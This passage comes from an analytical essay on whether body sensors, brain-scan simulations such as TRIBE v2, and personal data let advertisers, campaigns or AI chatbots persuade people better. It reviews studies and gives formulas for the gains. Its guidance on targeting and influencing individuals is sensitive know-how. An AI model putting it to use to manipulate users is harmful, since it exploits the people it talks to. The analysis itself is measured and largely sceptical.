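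The second figure means a typical measure accounts for about 11% of the variation in the outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.61, so the true share could be below 1% or above a third. Results differed greatly between studies, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for this. The team also found signs of publication bias among the group comparisons, though the effect stayed significant after correction.

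The outcomes were purchase intention, brand attitude, evaluation of adverts, and preference. Researchers usually measure these by asking people, so the pooled figures mainly describe how well sensors agree with self-report. Such agreement doesn't help a persuader who can already ask. Suppose a sensor correlates at 0.33 with what people say they will buy, and what they say correlates at 0.5 with what they buy. If the sensor is related to purchases only through stated intentions, it will correlate with purchases at about 0.17 (0.33 × 0.5). That might be statistically significant in a large study, but the sensor wouldn't improve a prediction based on stated intentions.

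The July review, *Decoding Consumer Decision-Making in Digital Advertising Through Eye-Tracking and Physiological Signals*, covers 19 studies with more than 1,700 participants. Its outcomes range from attention and emotional arousal to choice, and its summary of results gives no pooled estimate. One of its main findings is that frontal gamma activity predicts commercial success beyond self-reported liking, which is consistent with what Boksem and Smidts found in 2015. It also reports that a machine-learning model used skin conductance and facial expressions to predict people's preferences among adverts with 81% accuracy, which again measures agreement with the viewer's own opinion.

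Neither meta-analysis measures how much adding a cheap sensor to self-report improves predictions of behaviour, the question that matters most here. The evidence on this still comes from a handful of individual studies, and their results conflict.

### What a watch or headset would pick up

By late 2026 many people own at least one device that could supply such signals. Most smartwatches measure pulse by shining light into the wrist, and some measure skin conductance. Some earbuds record pulse, several virtual reality headsets track the eyes and face, and a few headbands and headphones record EEG through a handful of electrodes. An ordinary webcam can capture heart rate and gaze as well as expressions. *Advertisement effectiveness estimation* describes measuring both from video of the face.

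An AI system does not automatically receive these recordings. When Apple launched its Vision Pro headset in 2024, it did not let apps see where users were looking until they selected something. People may also refuse to be recorded: when McDuff and colleagues recruited for their study, only 49% of those with a working webcam agreed to be filmed, although they would have been paid.

The recordings also get worse outside a laboratory. Even paid volunteers sitting in front of a screen produce a lot of unusable data.

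| Study | Setting | Data lost or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Dmochowski and colleagues | EEG in a shielded room, viewers asked to keep still | 16% to 20% of a typical viewer's recording |
| Veillette and colleagues | EEG in a laboratory | 2 of 18 people |
| Baldo and colleagues | Several sensors in a laboratory | EEG from 8 of 93 people, pulse from 7 |
| McDuff and colleagues | Webcams at home | No face found in 22% of frames |
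| Szirtes and colleagues | Webcams at home | About 35% of sessions |

Szirtes and colleagues write that participants often forgot about the camera and left the room, talked or ate. Someone cooking dinner while talking to an assistant would be even harder to record.

Everyday conditions degrade EEG signals more than those from the other sensors. Bazzani, Ravaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Is EEG Suitable for Marketing Research?*, explain that the brain's response to a single event is a few millionths of a volt, while background activity can reach 200 millionths. Eye movements and nearby electrical equipment add more noise. Researchers average over many trials to reduce this noise, but random noise falls only with the square root of the number of trials. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes 100 repetitions, far more than a persuader could get from one listener.

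Pulse and skin conductance are easier to record, but consumer devices usually measure them at worse sites on the body than laboratories do. Baldo and colleagues put electrodes on both wrists for pulse and on the fingertips for skin conductance. A watch reads one wrist, where arm movements disturb the light signal and the sweat glands respond less to emotion than those on the fingertips. Software can use the watch's motion sensor to ignore a faster pulse when the wearer is climbing stairs, but it can't rule out other causes, such as coffee, a worrying email on another screen or an argument in the next room.

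Suppose that one in ten of a chatbot's remarks provokes a strong reaction in the listener. The watch detects 60% of these reactions, but it also registers one after 15% of the other remarks, for unrelated reasons. Out of 1,000 remarks, the watch would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 135, so fewer than a third of its signals would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but false signals are a problem whenever strong reactions are rare and other causes of arousal are common.

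Even a genuine signal doesn't show whether a reaction is positive or negative, since excitement, fear and anger all make the palms sweat. A client who reacts strongly to a price may be delighted or insulted, and the salesman should respond in opposite ways. A chatbot could find out which by asking what the person thinks of the price. The sensor would help it decide when to ask, which might be valuable, but the chatbot would be relying on self-report for the answer.

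## Can an AI simulate brain responses instead of measuring them?

A brain-encoding model is an AI model that takes a video, sound or text and predicts the brain response it would evoke. Once researchers have trained one on scans of volunteers, anyone can run it on a new advert for a few cents, without measuring a viewer. If its predictions were as useful as real scans, a persuader could test thousands of messages this way.

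### How TRIBE v2 works

The best-known brain-encoding model is TRIBE, from Meta's research lab FAIR. In 2025 the original version won the Algonauts contest, in which 263 teams tried to predict four people's fMRI responses to films. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.215 with the real responses, compared with 0.210 for the runner-up. Meta released a larger version, TRIBE v2, in March 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

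TRIBE v2 gets its ability to process film from three existing AI models rather than from brain scans. V-JEPA 2 turns the pictures into lists of numbers called features, Wav2Vec-BERT does the same for the sound, and Llama 3.2 does it for the words. TRIBE v2 compresses these features and joins them into a single list for every half-second of film. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, combines 100 seconds of these lists, so the prediction for one scene can depend on earlier ones. The last layer uses the result to predict activity each second at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. In training, the team shifted the scans by five seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow.

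The last layer has separate settings for each volunteer in the training data. For a tenth of the training examples, the team replaced it with a shared layer that had no information about who was watching. This shared layer learned the typical response, and the model uses it to make predictions for people outside the training data.

Meta trained TRIBE v2 on 451.6 hours of scans from 25 people, who watched *Friends*, feature films and short clips or listened to podcasts. It then tested the model on 695 people from four other studies. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* instead reports that Meta trained it on all 720 people.

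### Why a simulation can beat a scan

In the test data with the clearest scans, 176 people watched the same film clips. TRIBE v2, which had never been given data from any of these people, made predictions that had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. This was about twice the correlation between the median viewer's own scan and the group average.

Much of a single scan is noise, such as the effects of heartbeat and head movement, as The Decoder points out. The model can't predict this noise from the film, so it learns only what tends to recur across recordings. Its prediction can therefore be a better guide to the typical response than a single scan, just as the average July temperature is a better guide to a typical July day than one day's reading.

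Neuroforecasting studies, however, scan about 30 people rather than one. If each viewer's scan correlates at 0.2 with the group's average response, the standard formula for averaging implies that the average of five viewers' scans would match the group response about as well as TRIBE v2 does. The average of thirty would correlate with it at about 0.75. This is a rough calculation from figures averaged over the whole cortex, but it suggests that the simulation is still a poor substitute for a proper study.

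The model is also least accurate where neuromarketers most need it. D'Ascoli and colleagues predicted activity in eight deeper regions, including the nucleus accumbens, but accuracy there was a third to a half of that in the cortex. Meta's public version covers only the cortex, so it omits the ventral striatum, the region with the best record of forecasting sales.

TRIBE v2 reproduces many known facts about which parts of the cortex respond to what. When the team gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted activity in the areas that respond to each of these in real people. In September 2026, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* compared the model's predictions with the results of an earlier experiment on two types of visualisation. The model got the direction of the difference right in 11 of 14 areas of cortex. Coin tosses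 would do that well about 3% of the time, though some of the predicted differences were close to zero.

### Ad-scoring tools

The Keyword, a marketing publication, noted soon after the release that Meta had not presented TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool. Meta's licence also forbids commercial use, but marketers and hobbyists still built ad-scoring tools on the model.

*Ad Brain Scorer* gives an uploaded advert seven scores, including "Memory Encoding" and "Reward & Motivation". It calculates each score by averaging predicted activity over regions that neuroscientists associate with that function. This is reverse inference from a predicted brain response rather than a measured one. The model doesn't predict activity in the ventral striatum, so the reward score uses areas at the front of the cortex instead.

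Another tool, *TRIBE v2 – Creative Neural Scoring*, costs about six cents per advert and gave one for holiday homes 27.1 out of 100. It lists the amygdala as a source of its emotion score and the hippocampus as a source of its memorability score, but it works from predictions for the cortical surface, which includes neither. The advert was also a still image, and *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) warns that still images are far outside what the model was built for, since its training videos all had natural motion.

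### Do simulated responses show which moments people replay?

One of these tools, *TRIBE2*, offers to "predict where your video loses the viewer". In July, Sahu and Pandey (2026) published a test of a very similar kind of prediction, *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. They ran TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy, talks and science. For each second, they reduced the predicted activity to one number, its overall strength across the cortex. They compared these numbers with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers went back to each part of a video.

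Viewers often replay the opening of a video, and predicted brain activity often fades after the opening, so the two curves could match even if the model detected nothing about the content. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed the smooth trend over time from both curves and correlated what remained. The average correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). For the loudness of the soundtrack, which is very easy to measure, it was 0.040, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

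They then looked for a signal that the overall average might have hidden. Activity in five separate brain networks and in cortical regions linked to value did no better. They also tried similarity between viewers, which had worked with real EEG. The released model can't simulate different viewers, so they built their own models of four people from public scans. The similarity of the four predicted responses correlated with replays at −0.04.

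In one analysis that seemed to succeed, Sahu and Pandey trained a statistical model to forecast replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity, testing it each time on a video left out of training. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with the real replay curves. The researchers then checked whether each forecast fitted its own video better than other videos.

| Forecast | Simple correction for time | Stricter correction for time |
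|---|---|---|
| From predicted brain activity, compared with the right video | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| From predicted brain activity, compared with other videos | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Average replay curve of the training videos, with no brain data | 0.47 | |

The average curve of the other videos did just as well without any brain data, because most videos share a similar replay pattern over the first minute and the statistical model had learned it. With the stricter correction, the model's forecast for one video fitted any other video equally well. An honest vendor could easily have stopped at 0.47 and advertised it, because the test used videos the model had not trained on.

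The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative that Sahu and Pandey specified, which is moderate evidence for no effect. The study can't show that the true correlation is exactly zero. They could not rule out a correlation of 0.1, though that would explain only 1% of the variation in replays. Noise in the replay data doesn't explain the low correlation, since they estimate that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9.

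The choice of target matters more. People may replay a moment because they loved it or because they missed a word. Most successful neuroforecasting also compared whole songs or adverts, not moments within them. Sahu and Pandey did check whether videos with stronger predicted activity got more views or likes, and found weak negative correlations that could all be chance. But YouTube shows replay graphs only for popular videos, and the ones in their study had between 80,000 and 9 billion views. Because the sample included no flops, it was a weak test of whether the model can tell hits from flops. We also can't learn anything about the ventral striatum from this test, because the model omits it.

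### What a simulation can't know

A better brain-encoding model might do better on all of these tests, but its predictions would still depend only on the stimulus, and no amount of training data can change that. It would predict the same response to a car advert from a man who bought a car yesterday and a woman whose car has just broken down. Real scans of the two might show a difference.

A simulated response adds no information about the viewer. A persuader could in principle learn from the advert itself anything he can learn from the simulation. Feeding a person's own brain scans into the model does add information about that person, but it requires scanning them first. In tests by d'Ascoli and colleagues, up to an hour of these scans improved the model's predictions for that person.

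A simulation could still help by describing the advert in a more useful form. A company with sales figures for 50 adverts can't learn much from millions of pixels, but it might learn more from a summary of what human brains respond to. The scans used to train TRIBE v2 contain information about people in general that isn't in the advert. But V-JEPA 2 and the other AI models already summarise the advert before TRIBE v2 predicts a brain response, so the simulation is only worth running if that prediction is a better summary than the features it came from.

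In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (July 2026) tested this on the memorability of short videos, meaning how likely people are to recognise them later. He used 499 clips from the Memento10k collection and 820 from VideoMem. He forecast each clip's memorability from TRIBE v2's predicted brain response and, separately, from V-JEPA 2 features, using the same simple statistical method for both. The table gives rank correlations between forecast and actual memorability for clips left out of the fitting.

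| Fitted on | Tested on | Predicted brain response | Visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

The predicted brain responses outperformed visual features on VideoMem but did worse on Memento10k. Rodrigues had planned to test the hypothesis that they would do better on Memento10k, and he reports that it failed. The difference between the datasets doesn't look like luck, because both results held in all ten random splits of the clips. He can't explain it, though VideoMem's longer clips may be part of the reason.

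The gain on VideoMem is some of the best evidence that simulating a brain response can add something. Rodrigues showed that simply compressing the visual features did not reproduce this gain. Even on Memento10k, adding the simulated brain responses to the visual features raised the correlation from 0.594 to 0.609.

But the comparison may have been unfair to the visual features. Rodrigues describes using 1,024 numbers for each clip, while D'Ascoli's team describes feeding TRIBE v2 features from many layers of V-JEPA 2, each with 1,280 numbers. The predicted responses may therefore have drawn on visual information that the comparison left out. A stricter test would pass all the same features through a similar network trained on something other than brain scans. If that network did equally well, training on brain scans would not explain the result. Rodrigues also notes that recent systems using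 vision-language features and no brain data reach about 0.67 to 0.74 on memorability.

### The best case for simulation

The clearest successes of 2026 came from using simulated brain scans to help interpret real ones. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct videos from the brain scans of people who had watched them. When the real scans for 3,888 video clips were discarded, using simulated scans as extra training data recovered most of the lost performance. Simulation could therefore reduce the number of real scans needed to train such a model, but a persuader would still need a brain recording of the target.

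Brain-encoding models will probably also become more accurate. TRIBE v2's accuracy rose steadily with more hours of training data and was still rising when the team ran out of data. Other teams are building models for other signals. Concept2Brain, for example, simulates EEG responses to pictures and text (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*).

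The main advantage of a simulation is that a computer can run it repeatedly. *NEvo* (2026) presents a system that generates videos, predicts how strongly each would activate a chosen brain region, then combines and alters the descriptions of the highest-scoring ones to make the next batch. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) proposes using TRIBE v2 similarly in neuromarketing, to optimise a message against its predicted brain response before testing it on people. A company could score 1,000 versions of an advert for $60, at six cents each, while a scanning study of 50 products costs about €30,000.

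Such a search finds the advert with the highest predicted activity, which is useful only if predicted activity correlates with sales. The replay test gives no reason to think it does. A search through thousands of versions will also tend to select adverts that the model overrates, because an advert can reach the top through the model's error as well as its own quality. The company would still need to test the winners on real people, and it could use their clicks and purchases to improve its adverts without a simulated brain.

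*EEG-World* shows that a prediction of the average brain response leaves out information relevant to persuading one particular person. A linear encoding model matched the average response across viewers more closely, but the paper's new model, which carries an estimate of the viewer's brain state forward in time, forecast each viewer's EEG more accurately. Averaging removes the part of the signal that depends on that state, so a persuader who wanted to know that state would have to measure the viewer.

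## How much influence does a better prediction buy?

Forecasting people's reactions helps a persuader only if it leads him to choose better messages. The benefit depends on how accurate the forecasts are, how many messages there are to choose from, and how much their effects differ. A short formula combines these three factors and lets us use the results of brain-scanning studies to estimate gains in votes or donations.

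### Choosing the best of ten messages

Suppose a charity has ten versions of an appeal letter. It doesn't know how much each would raise, but it has a forecast for each and sends the version with the highest one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the versions' true effects, and *R* the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects. A version whose forecast is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a true effect *R* × σ above average. The highest of ten forecasts is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average. So the charity can expect to beat a randomly chosen version by

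gain = *R* × σ × *e*(*n*),

where *e*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If σ is £2,000 and *R* is 0.5, the gain is about £1,540.

The formula assumes that forecasts and true effects follow a bell curve, that all versions cost the same to send, and that the versions are separate ideas rather than small variations on one idea. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* derives a closely related formula for the value of an experiment.

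Real effects may include more extreme successes than a bell curve would predict. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that when most of the gains come from rare, unpredictable hits, it is better to try many ideas in small tests than a few in large ones. A forecast that works for typical messages may miss such a hit, as brain scans missed the German supermarket chain's surprise bestseller.

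### What a brain signal adds

Suppose the charity's forecasts come from a survey and have an *R* of 0.50. The charity then adds a brain signal as strong as the one in the pooled analysis of 16 fMRI datasets, which Dolan reports as *d* = 0.22, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11. If the signal is unrelated to the survey answers, the squared correlations add, so *R* rises to √(0.50² + 0.11²) = 0.512 and the charity's gain grows by only about 2.4%. Writing an eleventh version of the letter would help slightly more, because *e*(11) is 3% higher than *e*(10).

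Venkatraman and colleagues' study of 26 television adverts gives a much larger figure. Taken at face value, its adjusted R-squared values mean that *R* rose from 0.73 to 0.93 when the team added fMRI to self-report, which would increase the gain by 26%. To do as well without a scanner, a company would need to choose from about 24 adverts instead of ten.

Both calculations are illustrations, and the 26% is probably too high. The fMRI model uses too few adverts, has no out-of-sample test, and fits the sales data suspiciously well. The standard errors that Venkatraman and colleagues report imply that estimation error makes up about a third of the variation between the 26 elasticities, even if the five that a financial company supplied contain no error. A perfect forecast of the adverts' true effects would then have an R-squared of only about 0.67, but the fMRI model scored 0.856. The 0.67 ceiling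 is rough, partly because the team modelled the logarithms of the elasticities, but it suggests that the model was partly fitting noise.

The company terms in the model make the result even harder to believe. They account for differences between companies, which don't help a company choose among its own adverts. Removing that variation raises *R* from about 0.57 to 0.89 and the gain from scanning to 55%.

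The experiment on sharing news articles is a better guide because it had an out-of-sample test. There, adding the brain score to self-report raised *R* from 0.30 to 0.40. This rise was smaller than the one in the television study. It was larger in percentage terms, at a third, only because the self-report forecast was poor.

The same signal helps a persuader much more if they know little than if they already forecast well. In the table, the weak signal has a correlation of 0.11 with the true effects. The strong one explains 10% of the variation on its own, about as much as averaged brain activity did for pop songs and news articles. Both columns are for signals that don't overlap with the existing forecast, and any overlap would usually make the gains smaller.

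| *R* of the existing forecast | Extra gain from weak signal | Extra gain from strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 8% |

### How much do messages differ?

Even a perfect forecast is of little use if all the messages work about equally well. The best evidence on σ comes from archives of randomised tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns ran through Swayable, an online advert-testing company. The experiments covered 617 video adverts and more than 500,000 people. Participants watched either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive was complete, so campaigns couldn't leave out adverts that failed.

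Estimates from small samples differ by chance even if all adverts work equally well, so the team used a meta-analysis to separate this noise from true differences. The true standard deviation of the adverts' effects was about half the average effect. The table uses the slightly smaller spread between adverts in the same experiment, since a campaign chooses among its own adverts. All figures are percentage points of support, and the last three columns assume the campaign picks the best of ten adverts.

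| Elections | Average effect | σ | Gain from a survey with *R* = 0.50 | Added by raising *R* to 0.512 | Added by raising *R* from 0.73 to 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.26 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

For a presidential advert, using the weak brain signal would win about six more supporters per 100,000 viewers. Even with the optimistic figure from the television study, the gain would be only one per 1,000.

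Those effects were measured in a survey, straight after people watched an advert. The team expects much smaller effects in a real campaign, where people watch in different conditions and the effect has time to fade. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a conversion factor of about 100. The team assumes that the differences between adverts shrink in the same proportion as the average effect, but knows of no test of this.

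The effects of messages in other fields also differ modestly. Hewitt and colleagues cite an experiment in which 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination had effects ranging from one to three percentage points. They also cite an analysis of 4,964 website experiments, in which effects had a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units. On the same scale, even the 2018 political adverts' effects had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

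Small differences in persuasiveness can still matter a lot to someone who reaches millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that wins 25,000 votes by spending $5 million on advertising, or one vote for every $200. If it spent part of that money on testing adverts and then ran the best one, it would win about 15,000 more votes. Several members of the team have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, but the estimate follows from how much the adverts they measured varied in their effects.

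Campaigns can't easily get the same benefit by studying what good adverts have in common. Research assistants labelled the adverts for features such as tone, emotion and who was speaking. A feature predicted effectiveness consistently across elections in only one of 39 possible cases. "Pushy" adverts did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both groups of 2020 races, but this did not hold for voting. Intuition is also a poor guide. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* suggests that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. A brain signal could therefore help, but a campaign can also find out which adverts work by running an experiment.

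### Choosing a different message for each person

The formula also applies to personalisation if σ stands for how much the effects of the same messages vary from person to person. A donor who gives generously whatever the letter says doesn't add to σ. The charity gains from personalisation only if some donors respond best to one letter and others to another.

In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) illustrate this with a shop that can text its customers either "sale ends today" or a warning that few items are left. In one made-up case, average spending is 24.5 with one message and 26.5 with the other, and sending each customer the message that works better for them raises it to 26.9. In another case, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Customers' responses vary just as much as in the first case, but the second message is better for practically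 everyone, so personalisation adds nothing.

For two messages, their formula for the gain over the better single message is

gain = *s* × φ(δ/*s*) − δ × [1 − Φ(δ/*s*)],

where δ is the difference between the messages' average effects, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The remaining term, *s*, is the standard deviation of the difference between one person's responses to the two messages. It equals σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the spread of responses to one message and ρ is the correlation between people's responses to the two. If the persuader can forecast these differences only with accuracy *R*, we multiply *s* by *R*. When the two messages are equally good on average, the result is the selection formula again, with σ√(1 − ρ) as the spread and *e*(2) as the multiplier.

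When one message is better on average, a weak forecast adds very little. If δ and *s* are both one point, perfect knowledge of each person adds 0.083 points. A forecast with an *R* of 0.5 adds only 0.004, about a twentieth as much, because it rarely justifies switching from the message that is better on average.

Shchetkina and Berman applied their model to two large field experiments on flu vaccination. Choosing a message for each person beat the best single message by 4% in an experiment with 22 messages at Walmart, and by 18% in one with 19 messages at two American health systems, Penn and Geisinger. People's predictable responses varied more in the second experiment, largely because the researchers had more relevant data about the patients, and this accounted for most of the difference between the two gains. Better data about people can therefore help, but in both experiments, making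 the messages appeal to more different kinds of people would have helped more than increasing the variation in predictable responses by the same percentage.

Better prediction can bring larger gains in political persuasion. In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested adverts about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 Americans and used the results to train a model that matched adverts to people. They then showed another group of more than 5,000 people the best single advert, a random one, one the model chose for them, or only basic information about the policy. According to MIT News's *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, matching adverts to a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit. The advantage varied a lot between the two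 policies and was smaller in a second experiment.

If the best single advert moved support by three points, a 70% improvement would add 2.1 points. That is far more than a brain signal would add to the choice of one advert for everyone, and the persuader can get it by matching adverts to people using a fact they will often state when asked. If a sensor then made the matching 2.4% more accurate, as in the charity example, and the gain rose in proportion, the sensor would add about 0.05 points.

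Further traits added nothing, which is a bad sign for sensors but not a decisive one, because a pulse reading, unlike age or party, can reflect a passing mood. Personalised text from language models doesn't always help either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that tailored messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

### Brain signals against clicks and purchases

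A large platform can observe what people buy, so it doesn't have to infer this from brain activity. It can also run A/B tests, which show different versions of a message to randomly chosen users and compare the results. These tests measure the outcome directly, and their error shrinks as the platform includes more users in them.

Suppose about 1% of viewers click on an online shop's adverts, and the adverts' true click rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how accurately a test ranks the adverts, and how much a strong brain signal, one that explains 10% of the variation in click rates, would improve that accuracy.

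| Users shown each advert | *R* of the test | Extra gain from the brain signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | less than 0.1% |

On these assumptions, the brain signal is as useful as showing each advert to 1,100 more users. Scanning costs about €600 per product, whereas a platform with a billion users could find another 1,100 almost immediately. The platform can also use its tests to learn which kinds of people respond to which message, and it can learn a lot about each person's tastes from their past purchases.

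This advantage depends on seeing the outcome quickly and often. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling widgets learns whether each person bought one and can keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns get much less reliable information about what people think and how they vote. Clicks are a poor substitute, since someone may click on an advert out of anger and still vote the other way.

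Scanning looks much more competitive in politics. To match a signal that explains 10% of the variation between presidential adverts, a campaign would need yes-or-no answers from about 2,550 people per advert. At the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume, this would cost about $6,400, roughly ten times as much as scanning. If the signal's correlation were only 0.11, about 280 people would be enough, and asking them would cost about as much as scanning. Campaigns need fewer people if they ask for answers on a finer scale and allow for party loyalty. There is also little evidence that scans predict votes as well as they predicted song sales.

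The platform's advantage also disappears for new kinds of product, which have no sales history, and for rare decisions such as choosing a pension or buying a house. A company launching a familiar snack can learn from last year's snacks, but past purchases are less useful for predicting sales of an innovative product, the kind for which scans had their clearest advantage in the German supermarket study. A platform can test adverts for a new product once it goes on sale, so the scan's advantage may last only until the first few thousand people have seen them. The scan's advantage could last much longer for pensions and houses, because few people buy in any month and each person gives the persuader only a handful of chances to learn.

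Brain signals are hard to interpret without outcome data. A strong early response in the ventral striatum went with higher sales for pop songs but lower sales for German groceries. Someone selling pensions would need records of many earlier pension decisions, and brain recordings of people considering the same offers, to know whether a strong response meant a customer was about to sign or leave.

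## Does an AI persuade better when it has data about the person?

To test whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive, researchers give it facts about some of the people it talks to, withhold them for others, and compare how far the two groups change their minds. Ordinary facts such as age and politics have usually helped a little or not at all. In a recent experiment, an AI that received signals from people's bodies seemed to be much more persuasive, but the experiment's design makes it impossible to tell whether the signals were the reason.

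### The largest test

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

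The team randomly varied whether the models had personal data, and supplied it in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** The model received the person's initial rating and written explanation of it.
- **In fine-tuning.** The team trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's views, age, education, party and similar details.
- **In a reward model.** This is a separate AI model, trained here on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. The reward model had the person's data in about half of the conversations.

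The team estimated the benefit separately for each combination of study, model type and training method, then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the average effect. No method added more than one point in any study.

Other changes helped much more. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to produce text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. For example, using a reward model raised one small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9.

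Models that made more checkable claims also tended to persuade better, though the most persuasive models were often less accurate. Two strategies that focus on the listener, drawing out the person's views before arguing and appealing to their moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

A chatbot can learn a lot about someone in seven turns of conversation, and the 0.43 points are what the data added to that. Matching adverts to people produced a much larger gain in Tappin's 2022 experiment, but an advert can't adjust to its viewer as a chatbot can. A sensor would also have to improve on what the chatbot learns from the conversation.

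This result isn't an upper limit, though, because the reward model could choose only between replies to the same prompt, which limited how much the replies differed. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model choosing between different strategies would do better. Personal data might then help more too.

### Why some studies report larger gains

The best-known figure in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in short online debates against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person who did not have them.

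This figure combines the benefit of the data with the benefit of GPT-4 itself. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data separates the two. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and changed the *p*-value to 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment can't distinguish a tiny benefit from a very large one.

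*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, repeats the misreading by presenting 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The researchers personalised every persuasive text in their own experiment, so they could not have discovered the mistake from their results.

Salvi's team also told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" when it had personal data, but gave it no equivalent instruction when it did not, so some of the difference could come from the instruction rather than the data.

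Demographic facts may also be the wrong data. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz have argued that tailoring a message to someone's age or party won't help if the person doesn't care much about either, and that personality or moral values should work better. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found similar results for political adverts matched to personality.

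These studies relied heavily on people's judgements of how persuasive a message was, and a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's behaviour. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies and found that messages matched to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. Digital traces such as likes and posts predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality. After allowing for design flaws, the team found almost no benefit from inferring someone's personality and then tailoring a message to it.

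In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose AI adverts aimed at their personality over human-written ones 51.1% of the time. For AI adverts built on general appeals, such as authority or scarcity, the figure was 59.1%. Both figures compare AI with human writers, so neither isolates the effect of the personality data.

### When the wrong data makes a message worse

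A researcher can also make personalisation look more effective by comparing it with a message written for someone else. Suppose a religious conservative prefers a charity appeal written for religious conservatives to one written for secular liberals. The matched appeal may have been especially good, or the mismatched one may have put the reader off. The researcher would need to test a third appeal, written for no particular group, to tell which.

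Two studies compared messages that used a reader's true attributes, false ones or none. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested charity appeals written by GPT-4.5 and by people. Each participant in the charity study saw six posts and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. The table shows the political results and those of the second charity experiment, which had 642 participants.

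| Outcome | True data | No data | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political messages: shift in opinion, in percentage points | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |
| AI charity posts: rated persuasiveness, 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| All charity posts: average share of the bonus donated, across AI and human writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |

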